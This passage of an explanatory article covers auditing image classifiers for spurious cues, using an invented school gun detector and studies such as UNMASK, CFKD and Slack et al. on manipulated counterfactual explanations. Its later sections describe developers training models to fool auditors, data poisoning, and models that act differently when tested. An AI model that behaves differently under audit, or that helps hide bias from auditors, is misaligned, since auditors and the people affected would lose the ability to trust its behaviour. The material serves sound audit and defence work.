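| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
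| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 75% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The changes grow with the strength of the correlation in the training data, as they should if the method measures reliance on the cue. The chest drain results also show why an auditor needs to test both removing and adding the cue. For the most biased classifier, removing a drain lowered the score by only 0.04, so an auditor who ran only that test would have thought the cue nearly harmless. But adding a drain raised the score by 0.22. Removal may have had a smaller effect because the generator left traces of the real drains, or because patients with drains had other signs that kept the score high.

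The experiment had no control edits, but the classifiers trained on balanced data serve a similar purpose. For pacemakers, the balanced classifier's score changed by 0.12 on average, almost as much as the 0.15 for the classifier trained on the 75% data. But the balanced classifier's changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, while the other classifier's score fell by 0.14 after the pacemaker was removed. The direction of the change is therefore much better evidence than its size. Someone auditing a deployed product rarely has a balanced version of the same classifier, so the audit needs control edits.

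The results are changes in score across healthy and diseased patients, not counts of false positives. To count those, an auditor would apply the same edits to false positives and record how many fall below the threshold. Weng and colleagues warn that the generator can change signs of disease along with the cue, which they tried to prevent by training the cue classifier only on diseased images. They designed FastDiME for cues confined to a small area, so it would work better for a crisp packet than for blur.

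### Checking the cue on unedited images

Auditors can check an estimate made with edited images against real ones. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched ImageNet for harmful spurious features. They collected real photographs that show a class's spurious feature but not the object, and released them as Spurious ImageNet. Any prediction of that class on these photographs is a false positive, so counting the false positives measures how much a classifier relies on the feature. They found that the feature alone could be enough to trigger the prediction.

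For the camera system, the auditor would collect harmless frames with shiny packaging and count the alerts. The invented figures imply 17.5 alerts a day in 500 such frames, or 3.5%. The system also raises alerts on frames without packaging, 82.5 in about 9,500, or 0.87%, so the auditor would subtract that rate. The difference is 2.6 percentage points, the same as in the addition test. If the difference had been 6 points on real frames and 2.6 with edits, something that often accompanies packaging, such as the lighting in the canteen, would probably explain the other 3.4 points.

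In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2023) rank the images in each class by how strongly common spurious cues appear in them, then measure a classifier's bias as the gap in accuracy between the top and bottom of the ranking. An auditor could similarly rank harmless frames by how much shiny packaging they show and compare the alert rates at each end. This needs no image generator, but the frames at the two ends may also differ in other ways.

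Such comparisons take little enough work to run on every candidate cue before anyone makes a counterfactual. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. In its main task, the classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is more common in contradictions, so a classifier might learn to predict a contradiction whenever the word appears. A language model suggests such patterns and, for each one, writes a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. The procedure keeps only patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

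The next step uses texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, such as pairs with "never" that are not contradictions. If the classifier reports a contradiction more often on these than on texts without the pattern, the pattern is then tested with counterfactuals. For an alarm system, the auditor compares harmless images with and without the cue. The auditor can wrongly discard a cue at this step if something else hides its effect. For example, if students mostly eat crisps in a bright canteen where the cameras work unusually well, the raw counts might not show that packaging causes false alarms. The auditor should therefore still test any cue that the counterfactual images strongly suggested.

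To create a counterfactual, one language model rewrites the text without the pattern. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning relevant to the label has not changed. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how much the classifier's probability for the suspect label falls. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, but the counterfactuals confirmed only nine for the classifier BERT and six for RoBERTa. Neither classifier relied on one of the patterns, even though its association with a label was among the stronger ones, with odds ten times as high when the pattern was present. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a particular classifier uses a cue.

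In reviews labelled positive or negative, the procedure tested 13 patterns and confirmed none. This was expected, because words such as "excellent" are legitimate evidence of a positive review, and a rewritten review still contains other evidence. Retraining a film-review classifier to ignore the unconfirmed patterns barely changed its accuracy, which went from 92.1% to 91.9%.

In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the program usually removed them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of each one. An image editor that removes a packet and straightens the wrist in the same edit would cause the same problem.

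### Retraining the classifier

Once the auditor knows that a cue causes many false positives, the developer can try to train the classifier to ignore it. The counterfactual images can become training data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe a procedure for this called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD):

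1. A generator alters each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, decides whether the correct answer has really changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

For example, the generator might raise the gun score of a harmless frame by drawing a shiny packet. The teacher would label the new frame "no gun" because it still shows no gun, and the frame would join the training data. The generator might also cancel a correct alert by removing a packet while leaving the gun visible. That frame would keep the label "gun", which helps prevent the repaired classifier from missing guns.

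The procedure uses the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class to determine when to stop. This share rises as the classifier comes to rely on the right features. The teacher never has to name the cue but must judge many images. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, one round would take a person about 11 hours at ten seconds per counterfactual.

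The researchers measured accuracy separately for each of the two classes with and without the cue, then averaged the four results. Otherwise, a classifier that fails on a rare group could still score well. In their test on tissue samples, again with the hospital as the cue, CFKD raised the average from 55.3% to 78.7%. In a test on ovarian follicles, where the classifier relied on size instead of cell layers, the average rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

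The result depends heavily on the generator. When Bender and colleagues replaced their own generator, SCE, with DiME, the hospital score fell to 48.4%, lower than before the repair. On a simpler task, a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so extra images can do harm if the teacher doesn't judge them correctly. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer with enough of that data to train a teacher could often train a better classifier on it directly. People also served as teachers, but only on pictures of coloured squares.

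### A comparison of repair methods

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, compares CFKD with four other methods. It uses nine sets of images, eight of which have only 1,000 training and validation images and a very strong spurious correlation. In those eight, the rarest group has only ten images, eight for training and two for validation. The last two columns of the table concern one version of the hospital test, in which CFKD did badly:

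| Method | What it does | Mean of the nine average group accuracies | Hospital test, average group | Hospital test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 64.7% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with many errors | 71.3% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's signal inside the network | 75.2% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
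| RR-ClArC | Penalises the classifier for responding to that signal | 78.9% | 75.1% | 54.9% |
| CFKD | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | 84.1% | 75.4% | 36.2% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests. But in this version of the hospital test, it did not improve average performance, and it lowered performance on the worst group. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactual images and could not work out why, so a repair can evidently fail even when the images look plausible.

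This does not independently confirm the 2025 results, because both researchers also co-wrote that paper and all five CFKD scores that appear in both papers are identical. The unrepaired follicle classifier's score differs, at 72.5% instead of 65.9%, which reduces CFKD's gain on that task from 18 percentage points to 11.

The four methods other than CFKD need labels showing which training images contain the cue, and the researchers gave them correct ones. An automatic procedure for producing these labels worked well enough for only five of the nine sets. CFKD did not need the labels, but its teacher was again a model trained on balanced data.

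With only two validation images from the rarest group, choosing the best version of a repaired classifier was partly luck. On the follicles, P-ClArC reached 76.6%, but a version the researchers rejected because of its validation score would have reached 81.1%. Deep Feature Reweighting, the fastest and simplest method, reached 82.7% on the follicles, close to CFKD's 83.9%. It had 93 training images per group there, and did much better than on most of the smaller sets.

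That favours trying a simple repair first for the school cameras. There are 500 harmless frames with shiny packaging a day, and the developer can label several hundred of them. Frames with both packaging and a gun are the rare group, but the developer could stage them with replicas. Neuhaus and colleagues offer SpuFix, a repair that takes even less work. It reduces a classifier's reliance on spurious features that have already been identified, without retraining or more labels.

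A repair can reduce false positives by making the classifier miss more targets. Ravuru and Srivastava found an example in a toxic-comment classifier that had learned to associate mentions of certain groups of people with abuse. They applied the same repair method twice, once with the patterns that UNMASK had found and once with a simple list of words. For all eight groups, the UNMASK version was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. A gun detector trained to ignore shine could similarly miss more guns, since real guns can also be shiny.

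### Raising the threshold

An operator can also raise the threshold, which takes a minute and requires no training. Suppose that raising it from 0.60 to 0.70 cuts the camera system's false alerts from 100 a day to 50 but also cuts its sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 1.6%, but the system misses one in five guns instead of one in ten.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the base rate. It prevents 500 false alerts for each additional gun missed if one gun appears a day, and about 182,500 if one appears a year. The operator has to decide how many false alerts must be prevented to justify missing one more gun, which depends on how much harm each false alert does.

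A higher threshold also doesn't reduce the classifier's reliance on packaging. It removes the alerts with the lowest scores, whatever caused them. If packaging tends to produce scores around 0.90, nearly all 13 of its daily false alerts will remain, while the system will start to miss guns in blurred or distant footage. Before choosing this fix, the auditor should check the scores of the 26 false positives attributed to packaging. Raising the threshold only for images with packaging would be more targeted, but people could then make a gun less likely to trigger an alert by carrying a bag of crisps.

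To measure how much sensitivity a fix loses, the auditor needs images that contain the target, and a school system may have almost none from real use. If the classifier detects 90 of 100 replicas in staged images before the fix and 80 after it, the interval for the loss of sensitivity is about 4 to 16 percentage points. The loss in real footage could fall outside that range, because actors with replicas differ from real attackers.

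### Retesting with fresh images

Counting how many of the 200 original false positives disappear after a fix nearly always makes the fix look better than it is. The auditor chose those images because the old classifier got them wrong, and retraining changes many scores slightly. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier on the same data with a different random seed, and 20% of the old false positives disappear while an equal number of new ones appear on other images. A test on the original 200 would show a 20% improvement, even though the total number of false positives had not changed. If the developer used those images for retraining, the classifier may also have memorised them.

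The retest needs images that were not used in the audit or the repair, including some on which the old classifier raised no alert. They should come from the cameras rather than the developer's collection, which may share the training data's spurious correlations. One of Delzer and Bender's unrepaired classifiers labelled 99.0% of the validation images correctly because those images contained the same spurious correlation as the training data, but it scored 55.3% on test images without that correlation.

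Running the old and new versions on the same images is much better than comparing one day's false alerts before the fix with another day's after it. The day-to-day comparison won't work because, if packaging causes 13 of 100 daily alerts, the expected improvement is only slightly larger than the ordinary variation between days. Suppose that, on the same images over ten days, 200 false alerts come only from the old version and 70 only from the new one. The paired formula gives a reduction of about 10 to 16 false alerts a day. To find out whether the repair itself made the difference, the developer can train a third version in the same way but without the counterfactual images.

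The auditor should repeat the removal and addition tests on the new classifier, but passing them does not show that false alerts have fallen. Suppose that removing packaging now clears hardly any alerts, yet the school still gets 100 false alerts a day, as many as before the fix. The classifier has probably replaced packaging with another cue that also predicted the label in the training data, such as a hand held at the hip.

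Training data often contain several cues that could substitute for one another. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of repair methods, the cue-finding software sometimes grouped images by features they had not intended to study, such as a black bar that appeared in only one class of tissue samples, or the background colour in photographs of blond and non-blond people. The researchers had no labels for these features, so they couldn't measure whether the repaired classifiers relied on them.

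To check whether the repaired classifier now relies on a different cue, the auditor collects a new sample of its false positives, makes new counterfactual images and gives them to readers who don't know which cue the developer tried to remove. The auditor should also compare false-positive rates by site and by group of people, since a lower overall rate can hide an increase at one school. Sensitivity should be broken down the same way, with separate results for guns that appear with and without packaging, because a fix that reduces false positives on crisp packets may also make the classifier miss guns next to them.

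## What the audit can and cannot say about dependability

After a successful repair, the operator of the school cameras will want to hear that the gun detector is dependable. This is the strongest of several claims an auditor might make, and counterfactual images can't support it on their own. The table lists the claims from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This edit flips this image | The deployed classifier's output on the saved image, at the deployed threshold |
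| The classifier is sensitive to this cue | The same edit on many images, with control edits |
| The cue causes a stated share of false positives | A random sample of false positives, removal and addition tests, and a confidence interval |
| No other important cue exists | A large random sample in which nobody finds another cue, and a measured detection rate for each kind of cue |
| The classifier is dependable in use | Error rates from the field, including missed targets, for each site and group of people, and continued monitoring |

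An experiment can establish that shiny packaging causes about 13% of the detector's false positives. Showing that nothing else matters is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out cues that nobody has thought of. Dependability also involves how often the detector misses guns, which the auditor can't measure from a sample of false positives.

### One counterfactual among many

If removing the bag cancels an alert, other changes might have cancelled it too. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that a higher income and two more years of work would have led to approval. His model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so by his own rule he should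 have given her that explanation.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the procedure could have produced another one that ranks higher on the provider's own criterion. The definition doesn't mention intent, so an honest mistake also counts.

They then tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations, using census records. The imaginary provider ran DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, with ten random seeds per person and avoided results that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to have chosen the counterfactual closest to the original, an auditor could disprove the claim by rerunning the procedure. When the provider claimed to have chosen the one with the fewest changes, the first ten explanations all fitted the claim, but checking the first 100 revealed eight that did not.

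The quality of the explanations also doesn't show whether they hide sensitive features. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs on 500 people, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations looked better even though they hid the sensitive features.

A vendor of gun detectors has at least as much choice. It could make 50 counterfactuals of the Kenwood frame and publish one in which only the bag changes, leaving out those that straighten the wrist. A deterministic method, such as the pixel-value method of Kelly and colleagues, narrows the choice somewhat because anyone who repeats it with the same settings gets the same image. But the vendor may have tried several settings first.

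*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) describes an image method that depends very little on where its search starts. The researchers ran it from 15 starting points per picture, turning cats into dogs and adding smiles to faces. The results for each picture were several times more alike than typical images of the target class. This makes an explanation easier to reproduce, but there may be others that the search misses. For example, if it always changes the bag, it will never show that the wrist mattered too.

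### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an auditor makes and reads counterfactuals for 200 randomly sampled false positives and finds no spurious cue. The auditor can turn the earlier sample-size rule round to find s, the largest share of false positives that such a cue could cause and still have a 5% chance of escaping the sample:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the cue causes less than about 1.5% of false positives, if the procedure would have detected every case in the sample. If it detects only a share r of the cases, the upper bound rises to about 1.5% / r, which is 2.5% at a detection rate of 60% and 15% at a rate of 10%. If the procedure never detects cues of that kind, a clean result is no evidence that they don't cause false positives.

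The auditor therefore has to plant cues of each kind and measure the detection rate for each kind separately. Suppose there are three planted cues, and for each one the auditor has 40 test images that the cue caused the classifier to flag falsely. Readers identify the cue in 38 of the sticker images, 24 of the bent-wrist images and none of the blurred images. The upper bounds are about 1.6% for stickers and 2.5% for posture, and there is no useful bound for blur.

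These detection rates are estimates. With 24 successes in 40, the true rate could be as low as about 46%, which raises the bound for posture to 3.2%. With 38 in 40, it could be as low as about 85%, which raises the bound for stickers to 1.8%. Because either the sample of false positives or the test of the readers could be unrepresentative, the confidence in each combined bound is at least 90%, not 95%. Planted cues may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the real bounds higher still.

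A share of 1.5% can still be a lot of alerts. The invented camera system raises about 36,500 false alerts a year, so a cue just below the bound could cause about 540 of them, and one of those could bring armed police to a school.

The bound also covers only the conditions in which the auditor collected the sample. A condition present in one in 1,000 false positives has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 200. A condition that has not yet arisen can't appear, so a sample from June can't rule out that snow will cause false alerts in January.

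The audit can also miss cues because of limits in the generator or the readers. A generator trained only on frames from dry days probably can't draw raindrops on the lens, and readers can't report a pattern they can't see or describe. The detection rate for such cues is close to zero, but the auditor would discover this only by planting one, which requires thinking of it first. An auditor can therefore put limits on the cues that the procedure has been shown to detect, but can't claim that no other important cue exists.

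### Errors without a spurious cue

Even a complete list of spurious cues would not show whether the detector is dependable. In the earlier example, packaging and the bent wrist together accounted for 25 of the 100 daily false alerts. Removing all 25 while keeping sensitivity at 90% would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The other 75 might come from phones that really look like guns, from noise or from a low threshold. The skin-lesion audit found a similar false positive, a harmless lesion that the dermatologists would also have wanted to biopsy.

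A classifier can also rely on a suspect cue and still be more accurate than others. In the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, darker surrounding skin featured most prominently in the counterfactuals of SIIM-ISIC, a classifier trained only on images of light skin. Yet SIIM-ISIC was the most accurate of the five classifiers on ordinary clinical photographs. It may still make more errors on dark skin that don't show in its average accuracy, but the ranking of cues would not have helped anyone predict which classifier was most accurate overall.

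DeGrave and colleagues also tested the five classifiers on photographs from Stanford's clinics that included diverse skin tones and rare diseases, and none performed satisfactorily. Of their three image collections, only this one was known not to overlap with any classifier's training data. The test required no counterfactual images, and a buyer would probably learn more from its result than from any list of cues.

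An audit of the classifier also does not cover what people do with an alert. At Kenwood, reviewers cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway.

### Developers who want to mislead the auditor

The auditor may have to rely on the developer for the model, the data or even the finished explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can train a model whose counterfactuals make it look fair when it isn't.

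Their imaginary auditor checks a model for discrimination by comparing how far people with an unfavourable result would have to change to get a favourable one. If the average change needed is the same for two groups, the model appears fair. Step-by-step searches such as that of Wachter and colleagues can reach different counterfactuals depending on where they start.

The dishonest developer exploits this dependence. Searches that start from the original data end far away for both groups. But if the developer adds a small fixed change, δ, to the favoured group's data, the search ends much closer. In one example, adding half a year to a man's age led the search to a far easier way for him to get a loan.

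Training has two stages. In the first, the developer looks for a small δ that moves members of the favoured group to the favourable side of the decision, while keeping the model accurate. In the second, δ stays fixed and training minimises:

prediction error + average cost for the favoured group after adding δ + (average cost for the protected group − average cost for the favoured group)²

The squared term uses the original data, so it makes the model look fair to the auditor. The middle term creates the hidden advantage.

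Slack and colleagues tried this against four search methods on two tabular datasets. Communities and Crime has 99 numerical features for predicting violent crime in US communities, and German Credit has 7 for predicting credit risk. The manipulation worked best against Wachter's method on the crime data. Before the developer added δ, the average cost was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. Afterwards, the cost for the favoured communities fell twentyfold to 1.8.

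Across the eight combinations, the reported cost fell by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1. Some German Credit figures are inconsistent with one another, so the exact reductions there are uncertain, but the cost clearly fell in every case. When the manipulation targeted DiCE on the crime data, an auditor might still notice the gap between the two groups' costs, which were 49.6 and 42.6. The manipulation lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points.

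Slack and colleagues found three possible defences. One is to start each search from the data with random noise added, which worked better than the other two starting points they tried. It cut the reduction from twentyfold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%, compared with 81.2% for an honest model. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, as did requiring a smaller model, although a model with a quarter of the parameters was much less accurate. The developer in these experiments knew which search method the auditor would use, and Slack and colleagues leave open whether the manipulation would work against a method the developer did not know about.

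The attack is plausible for images, but they did not test it on them, so how well it would work is unknown. The manipulation worked better with 99 features than with 7, and they think the larger number made it easier, so it might be easier still with an image of 150,528 numbers. But the training procedure uses a matrix with one row and one column per feature. That matrix has 9,801 entries for the crime data and would have about 23 billion for the image, so a dishonest developer would have to approximate it or target a search that uses an autoencoder's shorter code.

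The developer can mislead auditors in other ways. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports that adding a small share of altered examples to the training data nearly always raised the cost of recourse significantly. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites work in which a company fools auditors by publishing a biased sample as proof of fairness, and describes making audits withstand advanced manipulation as an unsolved problem.

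A model may also behave differently when tested. Hinns and colleagues cite models that discriminated on real data but looked unbiased under two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Those methods feed the model altered inputs that often look unlike real data, so a model can treat them differently. A gun detector could similarly learn to recognise repainted frames and ignore packaging only in those frames. The auditor should therefore repeat some removal tests with staged photographs.

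The auditor should therefore draw the false positives from the raw log, run them on the deployed system, and choose the generator and seeds without telling the developer. Starting each search from several slightly noisy copies of the frame also helps. If the copies lead to completely different edits, the explanation is unstable, though this alone doesn't prove manipulation. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the same instability in ordinary gradient-based methods. It suggests keeping counterfactuals close to real data and producing a diverse set for each input.

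If the developer supplies only finished counterfactuals, the auditor can confirm that each one flips the classifier but can't tell whether they are typical. Hinns and colleagues describe one case in which an auditor can catch a false report from finished explanations, which is when a developer claims to use a simple linear model but the explanations imply a pattern that no linear model can produce. The claim must then be wrong. Modern image classifiers are too flexible for this check to be much use.

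### Counterfactual images and other evidence

Counterfactual images are still worth making because they can reveal problems that nobody has thought to test for. DeGrave and colleagues believe that saliency maps would have missed most of the attributes their readers found. The readers also noticed darker surrounding skin without being asked about it, whereas comparing error rates by skin tone would have required someone to think of skin tone first.

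Counterfactuals are also useful for refuting broad claims. If a vendor says that its detector responds only to the shape of a gun, the auditor can replace shiny packets with matt ones of the same shape. If this repeatedly cancels alerts and control edits don't, the claim is false. A few dozen images may be enough to show this, though no number of images could prove the claim true.

Field error rates measure what the operator most needs to know, and they include errors whose causes are unknown. If 100,000 independent harmless images produce 1,000 alerts, the false-positive rate is 1%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. Sensitivity is much harder to measure in a school because there are almost no real guns to detect.

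A classifier's error rate may stay low only while conditions stay the same. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that a classifier that relies on an unrelated cue can fail suddenly when the cue changes or disappears, especially on minority groups. For example, a clinic that always uses the same lamp might see few errors from a classifier that is sensitive to colour. The clinic could use the colour test from the skin-lesion audit to discover this sensitivity before buying a new lamp, which it could not do from its error rate alone.

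Subgroup tests can show whether the software raises more false alarms for some students than for others, which the Kenwood report left open. Suppose it raises alerts on 50 of 5,000 harmless images of one group and 100 of 5,000 of another. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.5. This is good evidence of unequal treatment even if the cause is unknown, and counterfactual images could help find it. DeGrave and colleagues advise regulators to compare performance across subgroups and to check that the test data resemble the images the device will process in use.

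Monitoring after the audit would detect a change like the mammography upgrade that tripled the share of flagged examinations, even if nobody had predicted it. An operator who can run only one of these checks should measure field error rates. Counterfactual images are most useful once those rates reveal a problem, or when conditions are about to change.

### Contents of the audit report

Hinns and colleagues recommend publishing the whole procedure behind an explanation, including its settings and random seeds. The report should give the computing budget in steps or classifier queries, because a faster computer can try more counterfactuals in the same time. They also suggest fixing the seeds in advance so nobody can select the most convenient results.

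For an audit of false positives, the report should state:

- the classifier's version, threshold and image processing, and who supplied the model and data
- the task, the cues that the parties considered illegitimate and the criteria for a fix, all as recorded before the audit
- the sites and dates of the sample, its size and the number of images set aside
- the generators, settings, seeds and number of attempts, including failures
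- the detection rate for each kind of planted cue, and how often readers reported cues that weren't there
- the share of false positives attributable to each cue, with its confidence interval and the results of the control edits
- the false-positive rate, sensitivity and precision by site and group, or a plain admission that nobody measured them
- the conditions and kinds of cue that the audit could not cover

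For the invented camera system, the conclusion might read: "Shiny packaging caused about 13% of false positives in June (range 8% to 18%). Packaging and a bent wrist together caused about 25% (range 19% to 31%). We found no other cue. Our tests suggest that any other single object causes less than 1.8% and any other posture less than 3.2%. We could not detect reliance on blur, and we did not measure how often the system misses guns." An operator can act on this conclusion, whereas "the system passed an independent audit" would leave out most of the important information.

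### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to declare some of these figures, namely accuracy levels and the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. Article 15, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires such systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 74*.

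An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A melanoma classifier sold as a medical device could therefore fall under the later date. A school's gun detector is harder to place, because the Act lists only particular uses within education and law enforcement.

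The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* summary also lists deliberate attacks that developers should guard against, including poisoned training data, poisoned models and adversarial examples. These defences protect a system from attackers, so they do little to help an auditor whom the developer is misleading.

The article sets no maximum false-positive rate and does not require counterfactual images. Under it, the European Commission should encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, and much will depend on which metrics these emphasise. A school would need the false-positive rate, the sensitivity and the precision at a realistic base rate. Overall accuracy would be almost useless to it. The invented camera system classifies 99% of images correctly even though more than 99% of its alerts are wrong, and a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly.
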